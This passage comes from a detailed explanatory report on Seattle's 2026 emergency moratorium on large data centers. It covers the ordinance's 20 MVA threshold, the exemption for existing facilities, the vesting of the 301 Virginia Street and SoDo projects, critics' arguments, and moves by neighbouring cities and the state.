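Rinck and Hollingsworth focused more on how little the council knew. Rinck said on May 20 that many of her questions from the first meeting were still unanswered, according to a transcript from tldrgov. She accepted this because the moratorium would give the council time to find answers. Hollingsworth said the bill and the resolution together were "not a knee-jerk reaction".

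The letters probably affected the council's pace most. It took only 40 days to go from announcing the bill to passing it 9–0.

### What Ordinance 127447 prohibits

Seattle's land use code had no definition of a data center, so the council added one. In the City of Seattle's text, a data center is a facility that

1. exists primarily to house and operate computer and networking equipment and to store and process digital data;
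2. has a capacity of more than 20 MVA; and
3. generally requires uninterruptible power supplies and related equipment, such as cooling, backup power and batteries.

A facility has to meet all three conditions. An office tower with a server room fails the first. A building full of servers with a capacity of 20 MVA or less fails the second, so it is not legally a data center in Seattle. The text does not define "facility" or specify how to measure capacity, so if a developer proposed two 20 MVA buildings side by side, city staff would have to decide whether to treat them as one facility.

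Lin told the committee on May 20 that the threshold came from a 20 MW definition in a state bill. He wanted Seattle, other cities and the state to use the same standard, but he expected the permanent rules to have different definitions. On May 1, the Seattle Mayor's Office's *Mayor Wilson identifies initial steps for action on data centers* (2026) had referred to a moratorium with a lower limit of 10 MW, close to the 10 MVA that City Light chose for its new rates. Under the council's higher limit, a developer can still apply to build a facility about 16 times as large as the average data center now in Seattle.

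The city can't accept, process or approve an application for a data center above 20 MVA. The halt covers new buildings, expansions and changes of use, so a landlord can't convert a warehouse into a large data center. It also covers data centers that are part of a larger project. The council told the permit department to require applicants to state their electrical capacity in MVA so that the city can enforce the limit.

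An ordinary Seattle ordinance takes effect about a month after the mayor signs it. An emergency ordinance takes effect immediately but needs votes from three-quarters of the council, or seven of nine members. The council also used its emergency powers to skip environmental review and to hold the public hearing after the vote. Its formal reason was "an imminent threat to public health and safety", which was strong wording given that none of the four companies had applied for electric service. The better, practical reason was that a month's notice would have let developers file applications before the halt began. Two large projects had already entered the permit process shortly before the vote.

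The moratorium lasts 365 days from June 11, 2026. State law normally limits a moratorium like this to six months, but allows a year if the city adopts a work plan for the studies it intends to do. The council's announcements mention a possible six-month extension, but the ordinance allows extensions for "one or more six-month periods". State law requires a hearing and findings of fact before each renewal.

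None of this applies to the project in Tukwila, because Washington's constitution lets a city regulate land only within its own limits. Tukwila has its own council, zoning code and permit office, so Seattle would never receive an application for that site. The county-wide ordinance that interested 350 Seattle in May would probably not cover Tukwila either, since King County's zoning applies only outside cities. Tukwila could pass its own moratorium, or the state could pass a law that covered both cities.

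### Resolution 32204 and the campaign's demands

Juarez sponsored the resolution, which states the council's position but does not have the force of law. Its full title, given in tldrgov's *Parks and City Light Committee* (2026), lists possible effects on the grid, water use, utility rates, land use, jobs and public health. In it, the council requests "engagement and cooperation from the Executive", meaning the mayor and her departments. Seattle City Council called the resolution "a strict policy framework", which is too strong a description of a request. The deadlines are in the work plan attached to the ordinance.

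In the resolution, the council said it intended to create a separate electricity rate for large data centers, and it followed through in July. The council also unanimously adopted council member Bob Kettle's amendment to also study how government, healthcare and education rely on existing data centers. Kettle told colleagues about a downtown data center that heats half a dozen nearby buildings and supports the city's first responders.

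The table compares the two measures with the requests made in the campaign's form, in the coalition's letter to the council, and by activists in early June.

| Demand | Who made it | What the council adopted |
|---|---|---|
| A moratorium on new data centers | Form and coalition letter | One year, only above 20 MVA |
| Refusal of the five proposed data centers | Form | No ruling on them; no applications at the requested sizes inside Seattle during the pause |
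| Refusal of any future data centers | Form | Not adopted |
| Time to consider whether any new data center would benefit the city | Coalition letter | Studies, followed by permanent rules |
| Expansions only for certain uses, such as emergency calls and healthcare | Activists in early June | Expansions for any operating data center |

The council's response was much closer to the coalition letter than to the form. According to The Guardian, activists favored a one-year moratorium over a ban because more groups would support it and it might stop the projects anyway. Ben Jones of 350 Seattle thought developers were unlikely to build if an AI market bubble burst during the year. That would depend on investors, though, whom the city can't influence.

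The ordinance kept a finding that data centers contribute to economic growth, although two speakers objected to it on May 20. One of them, Lauren Redfield of Washington AI Resistance, pointed to doubts about whether the AI industry would be profitable in the long term.

The ordinance does not ban the nondisclosure agreements criticized in the form letter. Its work plan proposes that operators disclose their emissions and their energy and water use. Those disclosures would tell residents about a data center in operation, but not about a company's first inquiry. Sundberg reported that by December state legislators were discussing a ban on such agreements with public agencies.

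### The exemption for existing data centers

Under an amendment that Lin sponsored, a facility that was operating when the ordinance took effect can apply to add up to 20 MVA during the moratorium. Krieg placed this exemption in the resolution, but it is in Section 2 of the ordinance and is legally binding. She also reported a "doomsday scenario" described by Adam Willems, the news editor of CHUM News, in which every existing data center uses the full allowance:

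30 facilities × 20 MVA = 600 MVA.

At a power factor of 0.95, that is 570 MW, about one and a half times the 369 MW that alarmed residents in April and more than half of Seattle's average electricity use. Jones told Krieg that the amendment "invalidates a large amount of what this moratorium was meant to accomplish."

Lin's reason was that smaller co-location data centers process data for 911 call centers, hospitals, universities and cancer research. Activists asked the council to limit the exemption to facilities with such uses, but the council declined. That limit would have been hard to apply, because a co-location building can hold servers for both a hospital and an online retailer. But Lin's reason doesn't explain why the allowance is so large. The average existing data center uses a little over 1 MW, and Lin told KIRO 7 that 20 MVA is more than most of them use. An allowance of 5 MVA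 would still have let the average data center use about five times as much power as it does now.

The 600 MW case is very unlikely. The average facility would have to grow to about 17 times its current size, and some data centers occupy a single floor of a downtown building, where there is little space for more servers and cooling equipment. Seattle City Light could not supply that much power either, since it expects demand from all its customers to grow by only about 130 MW by 2035. The utility's policy for large data centers covers expanded service of 10 MVA or more, so an operator that wanted the full 20 MVA would have to pay the higher rate and wait until City Light had the power.

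Removing the exemption would also have changed less than the exemption's critics suggested. Under the ordinance, a 1 MVA facility would not count as a data center even if it grew to 20 MVA, so it could add 19 MVA without the exemption. The amendment raises that to 20 MVA. The 30 facilities now use about 37 MW in total. If none is already above the threshold, they could in theory add about 563 MVA without the exemption and 600 MVA with it. Developers can also propose any number of new buildings of 20 MVA or less, so the critics would have had a stronger case against the threshold.

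A few large expansions seem more plausible than thirty. Three expansions at the full 20 MVA would add about 57 MW, slightly more than the smallest of the three requests still open in late May. Operators could also request just under 10 MVA each, which might let them avoid City Light's higher rate.

### The work plan and the July hearing

The work plan sets deadlines for city departments throughout the year. Three had passed by early December 2026, and two of those had led to a public result.

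| Deadline | Task | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2026 | City Light's analysis and proposal on electricity | Rate class adopted in July; no separate report appears to be public |
| August 8, 2026 | Public hearing, within 60 days of the vote | Held July 15 |
| October 30, 2026 | Seattle Public Utilities' analysis and proposal on water | No published version found |
| January 2027 | Proposed zoning and development rules from the permit department | Not yet due |
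| February 1, 2027 | Community benefits framework from the Office of Sustainability and Environment | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Expected council action on the zoning rules | Not yet due |

The work has led to a new law only on electricity, and City Light had drafted most of that policy before the council voted on the moratorium. The zoning proposal will better show what the pause accomplished. The permit department has to consider minimum distances between data centers, building standards and separate treatment for large and small facilities, which would give the council a chance to reconsider the 20 MVA threshold. If the council votes in March as planned, less than three months will remain before the moratorium expires. A delay longer than that would probably force the council to renew it.

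In May, the draft plan described the community benefits framework as voluntary. Jones called voluntary agreements "part of the national data center playbook", a way for companies to offer benefits in place of taxes or enforceable rules. The adopted plan also lets the city write some of the benefits into permit requirements where it has the legal authority. These benefits could include affordable housing, daycare or heat for nearby buildings. It is unclear whether Jones's criticism led to the change.

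Wilson's office also promised a report on the economic effects of data centers, including where companies would probably build if Seattle restricted them permanently. The report had no deadline and does not appear to be public. Wilson has not committed to allowing large data centers after the pause. She told The Guardian it was "unclear" whether Seattle would ever want one.

The council held a public hearing on July 15. Nearly every speaker asked it to keep the restrictions, according to MyNorthwest's *‘Ban data centers entirely’*. Some wanted data centers to pay for new renewable power and grid improvements, and one thought residents should help decide how much capacity the city needed. Another asked officials to consider that large data centers might be incompatible with the city's climate goals. The council did not vote. MyNorthwest described the hearing as part of a decision about extending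 the moratorium, but state law required the hearing regardless of the council's plans, and the moratorium had almost 11 months left.

The council's membership will also change before it votes on the permanent rules. Krieg reported in June that Juarez, whom the council had appointed to her seat, would leave after the November election. Krieg expected business interests to try to weaken the rules and suggested that advocates seek places for workers and environmental experts on any advisory groups.

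### The case against the pause

The council heard little opposition to the moratorium in person. No official representative of a technology company spoke on June 9, according to CoStar's *Amazon’s hometown set to become biggest city to ban data center development*. The fullest criticism came later, in a Seattle Times opinion article that the University of Washington's political science department posted on its website.

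The article's economic argument begins with Quincy, in Grant County, where data centers have been built among potato fields over two decades. Taxes paid by the county's ten largest taxpayers, seven of them data centers, have risen nearly 1,300 percent, to $54 million in 2025. Quincy has built a new high school, a hospital and a fire station, and its poverty rate has fallen by about half in ten years. The article also cites a Brookings analysis of 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024. Private employment in those counties rose 4 to 5 percent over five to six years, and construction employment rose 11 percent.

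These benefits are substantial, but Seattle could not expect them on the same scale. The $54 million that transformed a small town would be a minor item in Seattle's multibillion-dollar budget. King County has well over a million jobs, so a 4 percent increase would mean more than 40,000 new jobs, far more than five buildings could plausibly create. Seattle would still gain some construction work. *Resolution on Data Centers and AI* (2026), from the county labor council MLK Labor, describes building trades members as "immensely proud" of their part in building this infrastructure.

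The article also warns that AI services will respond more slowly to people who live far from a data center, and that poorer residents will suffer most. Distance adds delay, but very little for Seattle. Quincy is about 120 miles away, and a signal in optical fiber could make the round trip in two or three thousandths of a second. A chatbot usually takes far longer to begin its answer.

Its best argument is that the city could have studied data centers and set electricity rates, water standards and noise limits without stopping applications. Anchorage has taken a similar approach, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It allows data centers in commercial and industrial zones if they meet noise and screening standards and show that the utility has enough capacity.

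Washington's vesting rule makes this approach riskier in Seattle. A city has to judge a complete permit application by the law in force when the developer filed it, so a company that applied during the studies could avoid any resulting zoning rules. The ordinance's findings similarly state that rules and fees should be in place before anyone files for a large data center. This justifies a short pause while the city writes its rules, but not repeated renewals if the departments miss their deadlines.

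Davis Wright Tremaine also describes a geopolitical objection, that restricting data centers is a concession to China. The firm cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the United States has about 74.5 percent of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips and China has about 14.1 percent. Delaying a few projects in one city by a year would not noticeably change that balance, but a national moratorium like the one Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March might.

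Developers may build elsewhere, which is a more serious problem for the moratorium's supporters. The Seattle Times article predicts that data centers "will rise in counties that want them" and fund schools there. Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers that "contingency locations are a must", so companies may already have other sites in mind. A project that moved to eastern Washington or Oregon would use just as much electricity, as Joe Nguyen of the chamber of commerce had pointed out, and its emissions could be higher if the new site relied more on gas.

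Supporters reply that Seattle can set an example. Audrey Wang Gosselin, a 350 Seattle board member who also opposed data centers in other communities, told The Guardian that a victory in a technology city could set a precedent for the state. In July, *Federal Way passes 1-year moratorium on data centers* (Josie, 2026) reported that Federal Way had joined Seattle, Burien and other Washington cities with similar measures. These measures leave developers fewer alternatives near Seattle but do not stop them from going to Quincy or Umatilla.

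A state law could cover data centers in Quincy and Tukwila, but not in Oregon. On November 30, Governor Bob Ferguson announced he wanted Washington to adopt the country's most comprehensive data center regulations during the 2027 session. Representative Beth Doglio and Senator Victoria Hunt are preparing a bill with rules on electricity costs, water use and clean energy, similar to the one that failed in March. Ferguson did not call for a moratorium, but a coalition of environmental and economic justice groups wants the state to stop all new data center construction for three years.

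## Projects the moratorium did not stop

Two large data centers had entered Seattle's permit process before Mayor Wilson signed the moratorium on June 11, and both can still go ahead. One would replace a downtown arts venue, and the other would be in SoDo. Krieg reported in October, citing The Seattle Times, that the two would add nearly 100 MW of demand to the city's grid at peak.

### How vesting protects an early application

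Vesting fixes which land use rules a city may apply to a project. Washington's *RCW 19.27.095 Building permit application* requires a city to consider a "valid and fully complete" building permit application under the zoning and other land use ordinances in effect on the day the developer filed it. In most other states, a developer generally gets this protection only after getting a permit and spending substantial money in reliance on it.

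In *Town of Woodway v. Snohomish County* (Owens, 2014), the Washington Supreme Court ruled that developers have a vested right to the regulations in effect when they file a complete application. The developer kept its rights even though a state board later found that the county had broken environmental law in adopting those regulations.

Seattle's moratorium bars the "filing, acceptance, processing, or approval" of applications for large data centers, with no exception for applications already under review. The city must still process any application that had vested by June 10 as if the council had never voted, because the moratorium is a land use ordinance and a city can't override a state statute. Without that statute, the moratorium would freeze both projects. The ban on processing still applies to applications filed before June 11 that had not vested, for example because they were incomplete.

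The type of application the developer filed also matters. The state statute covers building permits, which require detailed construction drawings and come late in a project's design. In *Potala Village Kirkland, LLC v. City of Kirkland* (Cox, 2014), the developer had filed a complete application for a shoreline permit, but not for a building permit, when Kirkland imposed a moratorium. The state Court of Appeals held that the shoreline application did not protect the project from the new zoning rules.

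Seattle's code gives developers other ways to vest. In *Erickson & Associates v. McLerran* (1994), the state Supreme Court upheld the city's rule at the time, under which a project vested when the developer filed a complete building permit application or when the city issued a master use permit, its main land use approval, whichever came first. The city later added an earlier date for some projects. *Request to Elect a Later Land Use Code Vesting Date*, a 2019 form from the Seattle Department of Construction and Inspections, shows that a project could vest on the day its developer applied for early design guidance, the first stage of the city's design review.

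That earliest date most likely explains why the moratorium did not stop the downtown project. Its developer had submitted renderings in May and was still working out how much power the building would need, which suggests it had filed an early design rather than finished construction drawings. It is unclear which date the city used for either project. In early June, GeekWire could not tell whether the moratorium would apply to the downtown project.

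A vested project is exempt from both the one-year moratorium and the zoning rules that the council expects to consider in March 2027, such as minimum distances between data centers. These two projects may therefore face fewer restrictions than any large data center proposed later.

Vesting does not, however, guarantee a permit or fix the price of electricity. City Light's July policy sets rates and contract terms, which are not land use rules, so both projects should still have to pay the higher rate for large data centers and wait in the utility's queue for power.

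### The data center at 301 Virginia Street

On May 29, ten days after the council introduced the moratorium bill, Digital Realty filed plans to demolish the former Bed Bath & Beyond store at Third Avenue and Virginia Street and put up a six-story building. Four floors would be a data center, and the rest would hold a lab, offices and shops. Digital Realty is a real estate investment trust based in Austin, Texas, with more than 300 data centers worldwide.

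The building would be a co-location data center. KIRO 7's *Data center planned for downtown Seattle in spite of looming moratorium* (2026) notes that Digital Realty also runs the data center in the Westin Building Exchange, a few blocks away. The company has not published the new building's power capacity. Krieg reports that the building is large enough that the moratorium would have blocked it, so its capacity must be more than 20 MVA.

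Its floor area is also uncertain. *Digital Realty Plans New Data Center in Seattle, Washington* (Oladimeji, 2026) gives a size of 58,000 square feet and says demolition and construction should begin in 2027. If that total were split equally among six floors, each would be less than 10,000 square feet. That seems small for a site that *Proposed 301 Virginia data center gains more detail, with public meeting ahead* (Seattle DJC, 2026) describes as the larger part of a full city block. The 58,000 square feet may be the area of the site.

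A Digital Realty spokesperson told the Puget Sound Business Journal that the project would be "a highly connected, network-dense facility, not an AI data center". In a network-dense building, many telecommunications and internet companies connect their equipment directly to one another, so data reaches its destination faster. Such buildings are most valuable near other network hubs, and the Westin Building is one of the region's main hubs. A company that wanted only to train AI models would have little reason to pay for downtown land. The description is therefore believable, but it isn't binding. Digital Realty's tenants would decide what to run on their servers, and some could use them to answer requests to AI systems.

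The description also makes no legal difference, because the moratorium and City Light's policy both depend on electrical capacity and don't distinguish AI from other computing. But many people who wrote to the council objected to AI itself, so the company had good reason to separate its project from the five requests that had set off the campaign.

According to Seattle DJC's *Why the new Bed Bath & Beyond data center plan* (2026), Digital Realty proposed in its May filing to alter an existing underground data center on the same block as 301 Virginia Street. The landowner, Clise Properties, also worked with Digital Realty on a system that pipes waste heat from the Westin Building across the street to warm Amazon's offices. A second data center nearby could supply more heat to downtown buildings, one of the benefits in the city's work plan. Neither Clise nor Digital Realty appears to have promised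 this for the site.

The store now houses Cannonball Arts, a contemporary art and music venue run by the producers of Bumbershoot, Seattle's annual arts festival. Resident Candice McGarvey asked KIRO 7, "Could we find a place for the arts?" She and others the station interviewed could accept the data center if it was environmentally sound, though a few street interviews are weak evidence of wider opinion. Seattle DJC calls the venue an interim tenant on a short lease, so Clise could probably have replaced it just as easily with an apartment tower or offices.

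### The October meeting and the environmental review

The permit department scheduled a public meeting on the downtown project for October, according to Seattle DJC's *Meeting on data center downtown* (2026). The meeting was remote, started at 5 p.m. and almost certainly took place on Tuesday, October 20. Krieg urged readers to attend in an article published late on the morning of October 20. The article gives the meeting date once as "Tuesday" and once as "Tuesday Oct. 17", but October 17 was a Saturday.

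350 Seattle asked its supporters to use the meeting to demand a delay for more environmental review. Under the State Environmental Policy Act, a city first decides whether a project is likely to do significant environmental harm. If so, the developer has to wait for an environmental impact statement, which is a detailed study of the harm, alternatives to the project and ways to reduce the damage. These studies often take a year or more. If the city finds that significant harm is unlikely, it can move on to the permit decision, sometimes after requiring changes.

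Vesting doesn't exempt a project from this review, because the act was in force long before May. The activists could therefore still hope, in Krieg's words, to "stop, slow, or mitigate" the project. Slowing it is the most realistic goal. A year's delay would push construction past 2027 and give the developer time to reconsider, particularly if City Light had no power available. But an impact statement informs a decision and does not by itself block a building.

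The activists may not get a full study, because a six-story building is modest for downtown Seattle and the site already has a large structure on it. The best grounds for a study are the ways a data center differs from an office building of the same size, chiefly its electricity use, cooling equipment and backup generator exhaust. But the city could decide that permit conditions, such as limits on when the operator tests the generators, would deal with the noise and exhaust.

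Influencing a permit review also takes different tactics from the ones that worked in the spring. Council members can change the law because many voters want them to, and 100,000 emails gave them a reason to hurry. Permit staff have to apply the existing law, so a thousand identical messages would probably influence them less than one engineer's estimate of the generators' emissions. The department does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

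### The building in SoDo

Krieg described the second project as a nine-story data center in SoDo but gave no address or developer. It is probably the one at 3625 First Avenue South, just south of the Spokane Street Viaduct.

The Carlyle Group, a global investment firm, bought that 4.6-acre property, then a cold-storage site, for $22 million about five years ago. Carlyle later tore down the buildings, and its broker offered the land as yard space. In the last week of April 2026, the engineering firm PacLand filed a plan there for an unnamed client. Miller reported that the plan was for a four-story data center, part of a three-building scheme of 266,000 to 320,000 square feet. The plan had a nominal value of $220 million. By June 22, Carlyle itself was proposing the project, and the plan had grown to nearly twice its original size.

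The growth fits Krieg's description, since doubling the floor area of a four-story building on the same footprint gives eight stories, close to nine. The timing also fits, because the first plan reached the city more than six weeks before the moratorium took effect. But no published account appears to directly connect the address with the nine-story building.

Another SoDo project is easy to confuse with it. *20MW Data Center Proposed for Starbucks' Seattle HQ in Washington* (Oladimeji, 2026) describes a plan by Colossus Data Center Advisors to put servers in Starbucks Center, the coffee company's headquarters. The data center would be split between the complex's nine-story main building and a six-story building at its southern end, and would reuse space that Amazon left in 2024.

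The Starbucks Center plan is probably not the project Krieg meant. Its capacity would be less than 20 MW, which is probably below the moratorium's threshold, so it would not need to vest. Digital Realty's four data center floors would also have to use about 80 MW of the combined total of nearly 100 MW, which is unlikely for a downtown building whose main purpose is connecting networks.

It is harder to tell whether the First Avenue South project was one of the five requests that City Light received before April. Sundberg reported that Equinix and Prologis were still considering two SoDo sites in late May. Carlyle was not on City Light's list, but it could still own the site of one of the requests, because data center companies often build on or lease property they don't own. Equinix is the more plausible partner, because Prologis already has a lot of industrial property in the area.

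One of the five requests may have been for the SoDo building, but nobody has shown that it was. Digital Realty's building needs more than 20 MVA, or about 19 MW, which leaves no more than about 80 MW for the SoDo building. Of the three remaining requests, those for 54 and 75 MW would fit within that limit, but the one for 120 MW would not. This is a rough check, since a developer can change its plans between asking about power and applying for a permit.

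If Carlyle enlarged the plan after June 11, opponents could argue that the change amounts to a new application, which the moratorium would bar. Miller's June report came 11 days after the signing, but the revised filing could easily predate the signing. Krieg's account implies that the city regards the nine-story version as safe from the moratorium.

### Comparing 100 MW with 369 MW

The two projects' combined demand is about 27 percent of the 369 MW in the proposals that started the campaign. At full load, they would use power equal to about 9 percent of the city's average use. At an average of 70 percent of full load, they would use about 70 MW, more than half of the growth in average demand that City Light expects from all its customers by 2035.

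The new total is much smaller than April's 369 MW, but the projects behind it are more likely to be built. The April figure came from companies that had only asked what a connection would cost, while the developers at Virginia Street and First Avenue South have identified sites and filed plans with the city. Both developers still need permits and a supply of electricity, and either could drop its project.

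Other projects can also continue, for reasons that have nothing to do with vesting.

| Project | Maximum demand | Why the moratorium doesn't stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 301 Virginia Street and the nine-story SoDo building | Nearly 100 MW together | Developers filed before June 11 |
| Starbucks Center | Less than 20 MW | Probably below the 20 MVA threshold |
| Equinix or Prologis site in Tukwila | 54, 75 or 120 MW | Outside Seattle |

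A substantial part of the demand that worried people in April could still come. If all of these projects went ahead, they would need roughly 155 to 240 MW, between two-fifths and two-thirds of the April total. That is an upper range, and the Tukwila request may have lapsed since late May.

### The campaign after June

On the day of the council's vote, Washington AI Resistance launched its People's AI Bill of Rights, a set of demands for state legislation. The vote gave the network a success to cite when promoting the demands. Its supporters also kept pressing the city, and a protest was due to follow the council's July 15 hearing, according to MyNorthwest.

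Some neighboring cities also passed moratoriums. Burien's matters most to the original dispute because City Light serves parts of Burien, and the city includes some of Boulevard Park, one of the areas the utility named in April. A developer that gave up on Seattle could not have built in Burien instead.

Federal Way followed on July 7 with a unanimous vote for a 12-month pause. The Seattle groups may have encouraged this indirectly, but the immediate cause was local residents' fear that a warehouse of about a million square feet, planned to replace the Wild Waves amusement park, would become a data center. The plans showed loading docks on two sides, which suggests an ordinary warehouse. Josie quotes the council president, Susan Honda, as saying that the city had received no data center applications. Honda also said that she and two colleagues had asked a man about building a data center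 at Wild Waves, and he had replied, "Absolutely not."

Federal Way's council also acted faster. Honda added the ordinance to the agenda at the start of the meeting, and the council passed it that evening, so developers had no time to file first. In Seattle, 42 days passed between the bill's announcement on April 30 and the mayor's signature, and Digital Realty filed during that time. The first plan for First Avenue South arrived in the days before the announcement, after Wilson and two council members had said publicly that they were exploring a moratorium. Miller pointed out in April that filing early could be a way to avoid one.

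Because Seattle could hold its public hearing after the vote, an emergency vote in early May might have stopped the downtown project, though probably not the SoDo project if that had already vested. But the council used the weeks before its actual vote to hear testimony and set the threshold, and an earlier bill might have blocked expansions that hospitals and 911 centers depend on. Still, Seattle's council members knew that large developers were interested in the city, which gave them a reason to hurry that Federal Way's council did not have.

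The next decisions are likely to come from the state. Governor Bob Ferguson wants regulation in the 2027 session, and Sundberg quotes him as "confident we will get that done." A coalition of advocates wants a three-year halt to construction. The proposals under discussion would require data centers to report their water and electricity use.

Rules about electricity costs and reporting could apply to any data center once it opened, including the vested projects at Virginia Street and First Avenue South, while a halt to construction could stop those projects from being built. The legislature can change the vesting statute, although developers would probably challenge a law that took away rights they already had. Digital Realty is due to begin construction in 2027, so whether a state moratorium came in time would depend on its wording and effective date.

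A three-year halt is unlikely to pass. Even House Bill 2515, which would only have regulated data centers, failed in March after intense lobbying by companies including Amazon and Microsoft. Ferguson's support makes a similar bill more likely to pass in 2027. The demand for a halt could still help the advocates by making strict regulation look moderate, as the campaign form's demand for a permanent ban may have done for Seattle's one-year pause.
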